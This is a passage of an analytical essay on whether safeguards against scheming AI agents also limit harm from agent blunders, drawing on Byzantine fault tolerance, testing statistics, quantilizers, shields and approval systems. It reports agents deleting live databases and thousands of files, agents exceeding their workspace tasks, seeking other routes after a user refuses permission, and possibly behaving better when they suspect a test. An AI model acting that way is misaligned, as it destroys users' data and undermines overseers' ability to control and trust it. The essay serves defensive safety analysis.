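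Planners also ignore actions that seem pointless. MIRI's dialogue includes a real example from a security blog. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, some of which contained bank statements or information about military sites in Iraq. Yudkowsky recommends designing the system so that it doesn't matter whether an attacker registers the domain, rather than asking how likely that is, as an ordinary paranoid might. This advice also applies to blunders, because a confused agent may do something that planners ruled out on the assumption that no agent would have a reason to do it.

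### From one incident to thousands

Suppose a company allows an agent to approve refunds of up to $1,000 without asking anyone. The planner expects a dishonest agent to steal $1,000 once or twice and then stop to avoid notice. But an agent that has misunderstood the refund policy could approve 5,000 refunds of $1,000 in a weekend, costing the company $5 million without exceeding the limit on any single refund.

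Limiting the loss from each incident limits the total loss only if the number of incidents is also limited. Security engineers know that thieves can steal many small amounts, so a well-designed defence against theft should also limit the total. Assuming an adversary will be cautious is a poor substitute for that limit, because a confused agent has no reason to be cautious. The limit also has to apply to the combined losses of every copy of the agent. A limit of $1,000 per agent allows 1,000 agents to lose $1 million, and a common cause could make all of them reach their limits on the same day.

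Judging actions one at a time can be misleading even if there are only a few. If a company has ten copies of a database, deleting any one does almost no harm because nine remain. An engineer who assessed each deletion separately, assuming the other copies were safe, might allow all ten. The inclusion argument therefore works only if the set A contains whole sequences of actions by all the agents involved.

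### When security makes accidents worse

Some safeguards against attackers increase the harm from accidents. A *fail-secure* electric door lock stays locked when the power goes out, so a burglar can't get in by cutting the electricity. But it can trap people during a fire unless they can still open the door from the inside. A *fail-safe* lock unlocks when the power goes out, which lets people escape but may let the burglar in.

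The same conflict can arise over data. A company that worries about theft may keep fewer backups, because every extra copy is something else to steal. Suppose this reduces the loss in a theft from 100 to 50 but raises the loss when a confused agent wipes the data from 1,000 to 5,000. A planner who considered only theft would count the change as an improvement, even though it saves 50 in a theft and adds 4,000 to the loss in a wipe.

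A company that fears a scheming agent might give its servers meaningless names to make the valuable ones harder to find, but a confused agent would then have one less clue that a server was live. A device that erases itself after ten wrong passwords protects its owner from a thief, but an agent that keeps trying an outdated password could erase it by mistake.

Safeguards can also lead honest users into new mistakes. Yudkowsky discusses password fields that hide what a person types in case somebody is looking over their shoulder. This makes a long password harder to enter correctly, so some people may type it into the browser's address bar, where they can see it, and then copy it into the password field. The browser may send whatever they type in the address bar to a company that suggests websites. He recommends a checkbox that lets users see the password.

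These conflicts often have a solution. A door can have a lock on the outside and a push bar on the inside. A company can keep several encrypted backups, which are less useful to a thief but still allow it to recover from a wipe. But encryption adds a new risk of accident, because losing the key makes every backup useless. An engineer has to check each safeguard against both attacks and accidents.

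### The success of Byzantine fault tolerance

The strongest example in favour of the inclusion argument is *Byzantine fault tolerance*, the ability of a group of computers to keep working correctly even if some of them behave arbitrarily. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. The practical problem was malfunctioning equipment, such as a sensor that reports different values to different computers. The paper required a method that works "regardless of what the traitors do", so the guarantee covers every behaviour and doesn't depend on guessing what the traitors want.

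Lamport and colleagues proved that if the generals send ordinary messages, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Suppose the generals are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. With a third lieutenant and still only one traitor, the lieutenants can compare what they heard and follow the majority.

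Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, turned this idea into a system fast enough for everyday use. It keeps copies of a service on n computers and tolerates up to f faulty ones, provided that:

n ≥ 3f + 1

If f of n computers are faulty, those f might never answer, so the system must be able to continue with n − f answers. But the computers that didn't answer may just be slow, in which case f of the answers received could be false. The remaining n − 2f correct answers must outnumber the f false ones. With four computers and one fault, for example, the system can rely on three answers, because at least two are correct. Castro and Liskov used this method for a file service and found it only 3% slower than an ordinary one. They designed the method to handle both malicious attacks and software errors.

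When computers sign their messages, preparing for malice can also protect against accidents. Lamport and colleagues give a simple signing method that is enough for random malfunctions. A computer multiplies the message, written as a number, by a secret odd number and keeps the remainder after dividing by P, a power of two. A broken computer that guesses the signature has a 1-in-P chance of being right. But an attacker could work out the secret number and use it to forge signatures. If the message is 3, P is 16 and the signature is 15, the secret number must be 5. Stopping an attacker takes proper cryptography, which also protects against a machine that produces signatures at random.

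### How Byzantine protection fails

The guarantee covers any behaviour by the faulty computers, but only while less than a third of the computers are faulty. Castro and Liskov assume that computers fail independently. To make this assumption more realistic, they suggest running different versions of the software on different operating systems, with different passwords and administrators. A common cause can still make a third or more of the computers fail together.

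This happened in February 2025 on Holesky, a test network for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers, called validators, extend by voting on each new block of entries. Its guarantees hold only if fewer than a third of the validators are faulty. According to Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, after an upgrade, three of the programs that validators used contained the same wrong address and accepted an invalid block. Most validators ran one of the three, so more than two-thirds of the network voted for the invalid block, although nobody was attacking the network. Developers found the cause within an hour and quickly released a correction, but the validators had already voted.

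Ethereum's defences against attackers then made the recovery harder. As *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* explains, a validator loses money if it casts certain votes for two conflicting versions of the record. This discourages an attacker from supporting both versions, but on Holesky it also trapped honest validators that had supported the wrong version by mistake and wanted to switch. A further penalty for seemingly inactive validators could also affect those on the correct version. The threat of penalties had not prevented the original error, and the network took about three weeks to recover.

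The Ethereum Foundation (2025) says the faulty settings were specific to the test networks and would not have caused trouble on the main network. Holesky therefore shows how the protection can fail but provides little evidence about how often it does.

*Majority Fork Protection* proposes dividing each validator among several operators that run different programs. The validator would stop voting when too few operators agree. In the paper's example, 30% of validators work this way, and 90% of the others support an invalid version. That version gets 63% of all votes, less than the two-thirds it needs to become final. The proposal works only if the operators' programs don't share a fault.

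Another limit, which matters more for AI agents, is that Byzantine fault tolerance protects a service from its own faulty computers but not from mistaken requests by authorized users. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty user could write garbage to a shared file. An agent that mistakenly asks to delete a live database is like this user. If four computers each held a copy of the database and all worked correctly, they would all carry out the request.

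The method doesn't keep data secret either, because one faulty computer may leak what it holds. In the copy-or-wipe example, the method would protect the company if one computer wiped its copy, but it would not prevent a theft.

### Limits that hold whatever the motive

People who favour preparing for adversaries could say that the planner in the copy-or-wipe example was bad at security. A competent engineer would limit what anybody with the agent's account can do, rather than try to predict the thief's choice. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend treating a possibly misaligned AI as an "untrusted insider", which leads them to ordinary measures such as access control. Castro and Liskov likewise use access control to limit the damage from faulty users, whatever made them faulty. An agent that can read customer data but not change it can't wipe the data, whether from malice, recklessness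 or confusion.

This reply is convincing for limits on what an agent can access, how much it can spend and which other systems it can reach. At PocketOS, a key that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion whether the agent was confused or reckless. Thinking about an adversary would also have helped because an engineer who expected an intruder would have searched for every key within the agent's reach, including the one it found. An engineer who expected only accidents might have checked just the keys the agent was supposed to use.

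Yudkowsky applies the same approach to AI systems that improve themselves. He recalls discussing a safeguard against an AI that improves too much overnight while nobody is watching. The other person thought such rapid improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that a programmer shouldn't have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and pause after a set amount until a person has checked it, which would work even if the improvement took a millisecond. He also prefers a list of permitted methods to a list of forbidden ones, because then the system can't use a method until somebody approves it, and nobody has to forbid a dangerous one in time.

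A company could limit deletions in a similar way. If the harness had paused Claude Code after every 100 deletions outside an approved location, the developer would have lost about 100 files instead of more than 48,000. But the harness would have needed to follow the links to find where the files really were. If it had relied on the folder names, as the agent did, every deletion would have appeared to be inside the approved test copy.

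A limit can also apply to the wrong quantity. Anderson and Needham describe prepaid electricity meters that accepted tokens bought in a shop. The designers protected the amount of money recorded on each token but not the price per unit of electricity, so people could make tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour and would run a meter almost forever. Similarly, a $100 spending limit doesn't protect a company from an agent that can delete a database without spending anything.

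The hardest problem is that agents need some authority to be useful. An agent that repairs a live database has to be able to change it, so the limit on worst-case harm may be the value of everything in it. Keeping backups out of the agent's reach or requiring approval for large changes would lower this limit, but both take money or time. Lamport and colleagues note that protection against arbitrary failures is expensive, and the only way to reduce the cost is to make assumptions about which failures may occur. If an engineer saves money by assuming that the agent is rational, the limit no longer covers blunders.

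Besides adversarial safeguards, Shah and colleagues list separate measures for mistakes, including more capable models and "shields" that check that an action is safe before the AI carries it out. Greater capability helps with mistakes, but it would make a misaligned model more dangerous.

### Even ideal learners have accidents

People may assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent would never destroy something by accident. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this is false for a broad class of idealized learners. They studied reinforcement learners that receive rewards between 0 and 1. A learner is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it eventually does as well as possible from its current situation:

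best achievable value − value the agent achieves → 0

Because optimality is defined relative to the agent's current situation, an agent that has fallen into a pit it can't escape counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could at the bottom.

To guarantee this in every such environment, the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button 1,000 times without reward. In some possible environment consistent with everything the agent has seen, the next press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that never pressed the button again would not be optimal there. The same is true after a million presses, so the agent can never permanently stop pressing the button. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, because an agent that received them could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues note that their result applies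 to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

Suppose that each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The risk compounds as it does over a long task, so the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 presses, and that chance approaches zero as the presses continue. With probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost these opportunities "incapacitated", because an advanced agent that can't harm itself must have lost much of its ability to act.

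The theorem applies to any event, including harm to others. If an exploring agent keeps getting chances to delete a database, and a particular way of using them always has at least some fixed probability of success, the agent will eventually delete it. The only way to avoid this is for the chances to disappear, and access control removes them in advance.

Cohen and colleagues criticize the common assumption of *ergodicity*, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. The assumption makes the mathematics easier, but it excludes the danger of irreversible actions, so a safety guarantee that depends on it doesn't cover them.

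The result shows that an agent can be very good at optimizing and still lack the knowledge it needs to avoid disaster. An ideal optimizer that knows which button is deadly won't press it, but a learner that doesn't know may have to press it to find out. A planner who expects a highly intelligent agent to avoid pointless destruction is therefore assuming both that the agent reasons well and that it knows which actions are destructive.

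The theorem describes behaviour over unlimited time and doesn't predict when an accident will happen. It doesn't apply directly to today's language-model agents, because they don't try every possible action forever. It doesn't apply to every ideal agent either. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs, may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. Trying the second button at the start has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so exploring is worthwhile. If the button still gives no reward at step 100, the expected value of another try is at most 0.46, and the agent stops. It accepts the risk of missing a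 better reward, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do.

Cohen and colleagues propose a safer learner called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot, and less often over time. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor. This works only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid disasters, and the long-run guarantee doesn't rule out a serious error along the way.

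They distinguish between a mentor who acts and one who only approves the agent's actions. They prefer approval if the mentor can recognize dangerous actions, because it interferes less. But in a complicated environment, a mentor might never take a certain dangerous series of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and might then fail to recognize the danger when an agent proposes it. For example, an engineer might have the safe habit of always renaming an old database before deleting it, but still approve an agent's script that skips the renaming.

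### Which limits carry over

A safeguard against an adversary also limits the harm from blunders if it restricts what the agent can do and works regardless of the agent's aims, fears or judgment.

| Safeguard | Does it limit harm from blunders? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Yes | The restriction covers every route, including keys the agent might find |
| A cap on total spending or deletions | Yes, for the quantity it caps | The cap covers all runs and all copies of the agent |
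| Byzantine fault tolerance | Yes, for faulty computers within a service | Fewer than a third are faulty, and authorized requests are correct |
| A cap on each incident | Only partly | Something else limits the number of incidents |
| Monitoring | Only partly | Somebody can stop or undo the damage in time |
| Penalties and the threat of shutdown | No | The agent knows that it is doing something wrong |
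| Defences against the adversary's best option | Not in general | The adversary's best option is also the most harmful one |
| Fewer backups, or automatic erasure | No, and they may increase it | Theft is a greater danger than loss |

A limit on harm that carries over from adversaries to blunders can still be too high to be useful. If an agent must work on a live database worth $10 million, a guarantee that it can't cause more than $10 million of harm won't reassure the owner much. The owner also needs to know how likely a loss of that size is. Studying an ideal adversary can't provide that probability, because an adversary deliberately looks for the worst opportunity, while a confused agent may come across it once in a thousand runs or once in a billion.

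## Can testing and engineering put a limit on blunders instead?

The owner of a $10 million database needs to know how likely an agent is to destroy it. Developers can estimate this by giving the agent many tasks in a copy of the owner's systems and counting the disasters. This kind of testing works better for blunders than for strategic harm. An agent that plans to destroy evidence may behave well whenever it suspects a test, so a clean record may not mean it is safe. But an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy doesn't know it is doing anything wrong, so it has no reason to act differently when watched.

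Tests can still make agents look safer than they are. An agent that recognizes a test may check its work more carefully, or hold back from a reckless action that it partly knows crosses a line. Test systems also tend to be tidier than real ones, with clear folder names and no forgotten access keys, so agents have fewer chances to get confused. Developers can reduce the second problem by copying the disorder of real systems into their tests.

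### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an agent causes a disaster with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. It gets through n runs without a disaster with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, n runs without a disaster show, at 95% confidence, that the disaster rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that an agent causes fewer than one disaster per million runs takes about three million runs without a disaster. If one disaster occurs during the test, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total for the same claim.

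Three million runs are expensive but possible. If each run takes an hour and costs $5, the test costs $15 million, and 10,000 copies of the agent can finish it in under two weeks. But a rate of one in a million is too high for some uses. Testing for a rate of one in a billion would take three billion runs and cost $15 billion at the same price per run.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers systems such as flight control, which may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise calls the levels of reliability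 that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

Fixing the faults that tests reveal makes software safer, but the remaining faults are harder to find. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one fault and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard for flight control. At ten inputs per second, finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

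### When the task or the model changes

The rule of three applies only if the test runs resemble real use. Suppose 5% of customers' tasks involve linked folders and the test includes none. Three million clean runs would then provide no evidence about those tasks. If the agent causes a disaster in one in 1,000 of them, the overall rate is at least 50 per million, even though the test seemed to show it was below one per million.

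Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't solve this. A developer who runs 100 tasks 30,000 times each also has three million runs, but has tested only 100 situations. If some situations cause an agent to make an error every time, a clean record shows only that they make up less than about 3% of all situations.

The estimate also covers only one model in one harness, so strictly, the count of test runs starts again after each update. Earlier results are still some evidence if little has changed, but a small change to a harness can have a large effect on a rare failure. A company that released a new model every two months would need 1.5 million test runs a month to keep supporting a failure rate of one in a million.

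Long tasks are also harder to test because the hazard rate may change as the agent works. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing failure rate requires even more testing, since testers have to put the system into states typical of each stage. For a week-long task, some tests would have to start on the fifth day, with four days of the agent's accumulated notes, summaries and mistakes.

Testers need far fewer runs if they concentrate on traps that tempt an agent into a destructive action. Suppose one real run in 1,000 contains a trap and the agent can do damage only there. If the agent gets through 3,000 traps safely, its failure rate per trap is probably below one in 1,000, so its disaster rate is below one in a million runs. Testing with ordinary runs would take a thousand times as many to show this, but testers who use traps must know how common they are and include every important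 kind.

### A limit based on ordinary mistakes

Another approach starts with behaviour whose risks people already know, such as that of human engineers, and limits how much worse an agent can be. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed one such agent, the *quantilizer*. It needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible action, such as how often an engineer would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps only the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random according to their base probabilities. It imitates the engineer if q is 1, and behaves more like an ideal optimizer as q gets smaller.

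Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, and c(a) its cost, which can't be negative. The actions that remain have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. Every other action gets a probability of zero. If an action lies on the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability. In every case:

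Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives the limit:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose an engineer who needs to free disk space wipes a live database once in a million attempts, and each wipe costs $1 million. The average cost is $1 per attempt. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's average cost can't exceed $100 per attempt. It reaches that limit if wiping the database is among the best 1% of ways to free space, because the quantilizer then does it once in 10,000 attempts. An ideal optimizer that maximized only free disk space, and had no better way to free it, would wipe the database every time, costing $1 million per attempt.

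A similar limit applies to the common practice of generating several drafts of an action and choosing the best. An action can be chosen only if at least one draft contains it, so choosing among 100 drafts makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is in a single draft.

The limit is only as good as the base distribution. If the base is an existing agent that wipes the database once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could do so once in ten. Repeated choices also weaken the limit. If a disaster takes three steps and the quantilizer chooses each separately, it can make the whole sequence up to 100³, or a million, times as likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing once between complete plans avoids this multiplication, but it requires knowing how likely an engineer is to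 follow each plan.

In practice, developers would have to train a model to imitate engineers, and the imitation would contain errors. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this difficulty in a related method, which penalizes an agent for departing from a base policy. A learned imitator rules out an action only when there is enough evidence that the person would never take it, so it could still act strangely in unfamiliar situations. The paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator that also avoids actions the person *might* never take. This imitator asks for help when it is unsure, so it may always need some human oversight.

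The requirement that costs can't be negative also matters. Suppose half of an engineer's actions have a hidden benefit of $1 million and the other half a hidden cost of $1 million. The engineer's hidden effects average zero, but a quantilizer could choose only harmful actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

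Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple control tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize those points leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better at the real task than the maximizing agents on all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, with q at 0.01 on the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. An earlier post, *when to use quantilization*, had left open whether useful real tasks satisfy the assumptions, and these small experiments don't settle it. The theorem is useful for reasoning about how much risk optimization adds to the ordinary risk, but developers can't yet rely on it to certify an agent.

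### Where safeguards break the chain

Destructive actions usually involve a false belief, more authority than the task needs, an irreversible operation and a missing check. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind list but do not test four main ways to reduce harm from mistakes: better capabilities, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, shields that verify actions, and staged deployment. More ordinary precautions include narrow permissions, delayed deletion and separate backups.

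| Safeguard | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Better capabilities | The agent has fewer false beliefs | Users give the agent more dangerous work |
| No deployment at extreme stakes | The agent has no authority over the worst outcomes | Nobody recognizes the stakes |
| Shields | Something checks the action first | The shield has the same false belief |
| Staged deployment | Fewer copies can fail before a correction | The fault is too rare to appear early |
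| Narrow permissions | The agent has less excess authority | The task itself requires dangerous access |
| Delayed deletion | The user can reverse a deletion for a while | Nobody notices in time |
| Separate backups | The user can restore lost data | The backups are old, incomplete or within the agent's reach |

The evidence for *better capabilities* is the fall in failure rates from one model to the next. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex specifically to leave users' edits alone, so its better score isn't due only to greater general ability. Developers who want fewer destructive actions probably have to train for that directly.

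The case for *avoiding extreme stakes* doesn't depend on experiments, but someone has to decide which stakes are too high. Butler and Finelli's calculations suggest a practical rule of keeping agents away from any task where the acceptable failure rate is lower than testing could ever demonstrate. This rule would exclude flight control but allow most office work.

A *shield* checks each proposed action and blocks unsafe ones. *ProSh* (2025) proves a limit on the expected cost of a learning agent that acts through such a shield. The proof assumes a mathematical model in which every harmful action already has a cost. A real shield has to determine those costs. It can easily check whether a folder is a link, because the operating system records that, but it can't easily check whether anybody still needs the files.

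### Approval fatigue

A person can also approve each action before the agent takes it, but this often fails because there are too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went ahead on automatic approval, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with the 80, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a user who approves the command `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code that file contains. These numbers don't measure how often approval works, since few people report a deletion they prevented.

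Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or tiredness, and a company that takes it as proof of trust could wrongly give the agent more authority.

Careful users can make the wrong decision too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as with the bare code that identified PocketOS's volume.

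One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. A user with 20 minutes a day for 500 requests would have 2.4 seconds for each. With 84% fewer requests, the user would have 15 seconds for each, enough to read most commands. But this helps only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly. If it includes a live folder by mistake, the agent can delete that folder without asking.

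Another AI model can review an agent's actions in place of the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this is often the only alternative to frequent permission requests that commercial agents offer, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewer. Automated review also makes mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. A reviewer based on a model similar to the agent's may also miss the same errors the agent does.

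A more selective system would save the user's attention for actions that could do lasting damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The system blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that requests should show whether the user can recover from the action. This would be more useful than showing only the command, as long as the software gets it right, because wrongly labeling a deletion as reversible could be worse than giving no information.

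### Limiting the damage that gets through

*Staged deployment* can protect later users, though not the first ones. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several experts supported it as a way to find unforeseen problems on a small scale. Others warned that it could miss risks that appear only with more users or more varied ones, and that it could give false assurance. Rare faults are easy to miss. If a fault causes a disaster once in 10,000 runs, a first stage of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 runs.

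*Narrow permissions* limit harm whatever the agent's motive, but they leave room for blunders inside the permitted area. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents stay within the allowed workspace but do more than they were asked. According to the study, agents are also designed to look for another route after a user refuses permission. This helps when the first route was merely inconvenient but is dangerous when the user meant to stop the whole plan, so the permissions need to cover the alternative routes as well.

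*Delayed deletion* keeps data for a set period after somebody asks to remove it. The evidence for it comes mainly from incidents. PocketOS noticed its loss well within the 48 hours that Railway's dashboard allowed, so the same delay on the API would very likely have prevented the crisis. A delay wouldn't help if people open the lost files only once a year. An agent told to free disk space might also empty the holding area, because deleted files take up space until they are permanently removed. Permanent removal therefore needs a separate permission that the agent doesn't have.

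*Separate backups* can save data even after the delay has run out, as Railway's copies at another site did for PocketOS, but they may be incomplete. A company that backs up once a day can lose up to a day's work, and one that has never tried to restore a backup doesn't know whether it can. Backups also can't undo actions outside the data, such as an email or payment an agent has already sent.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that developers should combine safeguards in layers rather than substitute one for another, because every safeguard has gaps. But layers can share a weakness. If an engineer mislabels a live database as a test copy, the permission rule, the shield and the person who approves deletions may all rely on that label.

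Testing can easily miss this kind of dependence. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that vote. Each fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures, so the engineers might conclude that the programs fail independently and estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low. A layer that works differently, such as an offline backup, is therefore worth more than another reviewer who reads the same label.

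### A million steps without an error

Engineering can also reduce errors within a task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used small language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with an error rate of one in 1,000 moves would almost certainly make a mistake before finishing.

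The researchers split the task into single moves. For each move, they gave a fresh copy of the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. They left out the rest of the history so that old mistakes and irrelevant text couldn't distract the model.

They then asked for the same move several times, until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each attempt is right with probability p, and all wrong attempts give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability:

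1 / [1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ]

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error.

| Accuracy of one attempt | No voting (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Practically zero | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | Practically zero | Practically zero | 34% | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 90% | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero | 98% |

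A few extra votes can therefore make up for a large difference in accuracy. The vote lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long costs only slightly more than ten times as much to run.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. In their tests, the error rate rose from roughly one in 1,000 for shorter answers to about one in ten for those longer than about 700 tokens. Long answers were too rare to affect the average much, but they tended to occur on the same moves, which made it more likely that several votes would be wrong together. Discarding these answers reduced how often the first two votes on a move were both wrong.

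With k at 3 and a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds. If errors on different moves are independent, this result supports an error rate below about three per million moves, by the rule of three. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system would solve the whole puzzle, because the researchers ran the full task once. The case that it would usually succeed depends on the formula.

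The method needs several conditions that real work often lacks. The task must be divisible into small steps, each with a short answer that software can compare with other answers. The correct answer must be more likely than any wrong one. Errors must also be only weakly correlated, since voting can't correct a mistake that most attempts share. For this puzzle, the researchers supplied the strategy and could calculate the correct answer to every step, which let them measure the model's accuracy before the full run. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long plan, not invent one. They also describe promising early experiments in which models divide up multiplication problems themselves.

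The deletion of a live database would break at least one of these conditions. If a misleading folder name leads every copy of the model to classify the data as disposable, the vote will be unanimous and wrong. Splitting a task into tiny steps can also hide the danger, because a copy given only the instruction to delete one folder has no access to a warning from an hour earlier. But Meyerson and colleagues note that small steps make agents easier to confine and audit. An agent that only proposes one move needs no authority to do anything else. Voting therefore seems best suited to long, routine work with clear rules, such as converting thousands of records, with permissions and backups to protect against errors that all the copies share.

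### Fewer blunders per run, but more runs

Even if all these measures work, total harm can rise. People use better agents more often and trust them with more valuable things. The average total harm in a year is:

expected harm = number of runs × hazard rate per run × average loss per incident

Suppose an early agent does a million runs a year and causes an incident once in 10,000 runs, with each incident costing $1,000 on average. Its successor is ten times as reliable, so customers use it for 50 million runs and give it access to systems where an incident costs $10,000.

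| | Early agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per year | 1 million | 50 million |
| Incidents per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Incidents per year | 100 | 500 |
| Average loss per incident | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Total loss per year | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Average loss per run | $0.10 | $0.10 |

The total loss is 50 times higher, even though the agent is ten times as reliable. To keep the total at $100,000, the hazard rate would have had to fall by a factor of 500. The cost per run hasn't changed, so no customer would notice a problem from it.

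Longer tasks have the same effect. If the length of tasks that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. For customers who always assign the longest tasks agents can finish, the hazard rate per hour of work would have to fall tenfold every year to keep the risk per task the same.

A rise in total harm isn't necessarily a reason to use agents less. The 50 million runs also produce 50 times as much work. If people would otherwise have done that work, with one incident per 50,000 tasks, they would have caused 1,000 incidents rather than the agents' 500. The comparison is less reassuring when nobody would otherwise have done the work, or when the losses fall on people who don't benefit. It also fails for disasters that society can't recover from, because the total probability of such a disaster matters more than the harm per run.

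Developers and customers can respond by expanding an agent's authority only as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Suppose an agent has completed 300,000 clean, representative runs, which supports a disaster rate below one in 100,000. A customer who plans a million runs a year should expect no more than ten disasters. If narrow permissions and backups limit the loss from each disaster to $1,000, the expected loss is at most $10,000 a year. To keep that limit while allowing losses of up to $10,000 per disaster, the customer would first need three million clean runs. The limit applies to the average, and if copies of the agent share a fault, several years' worth of disasters could still happen in one day.
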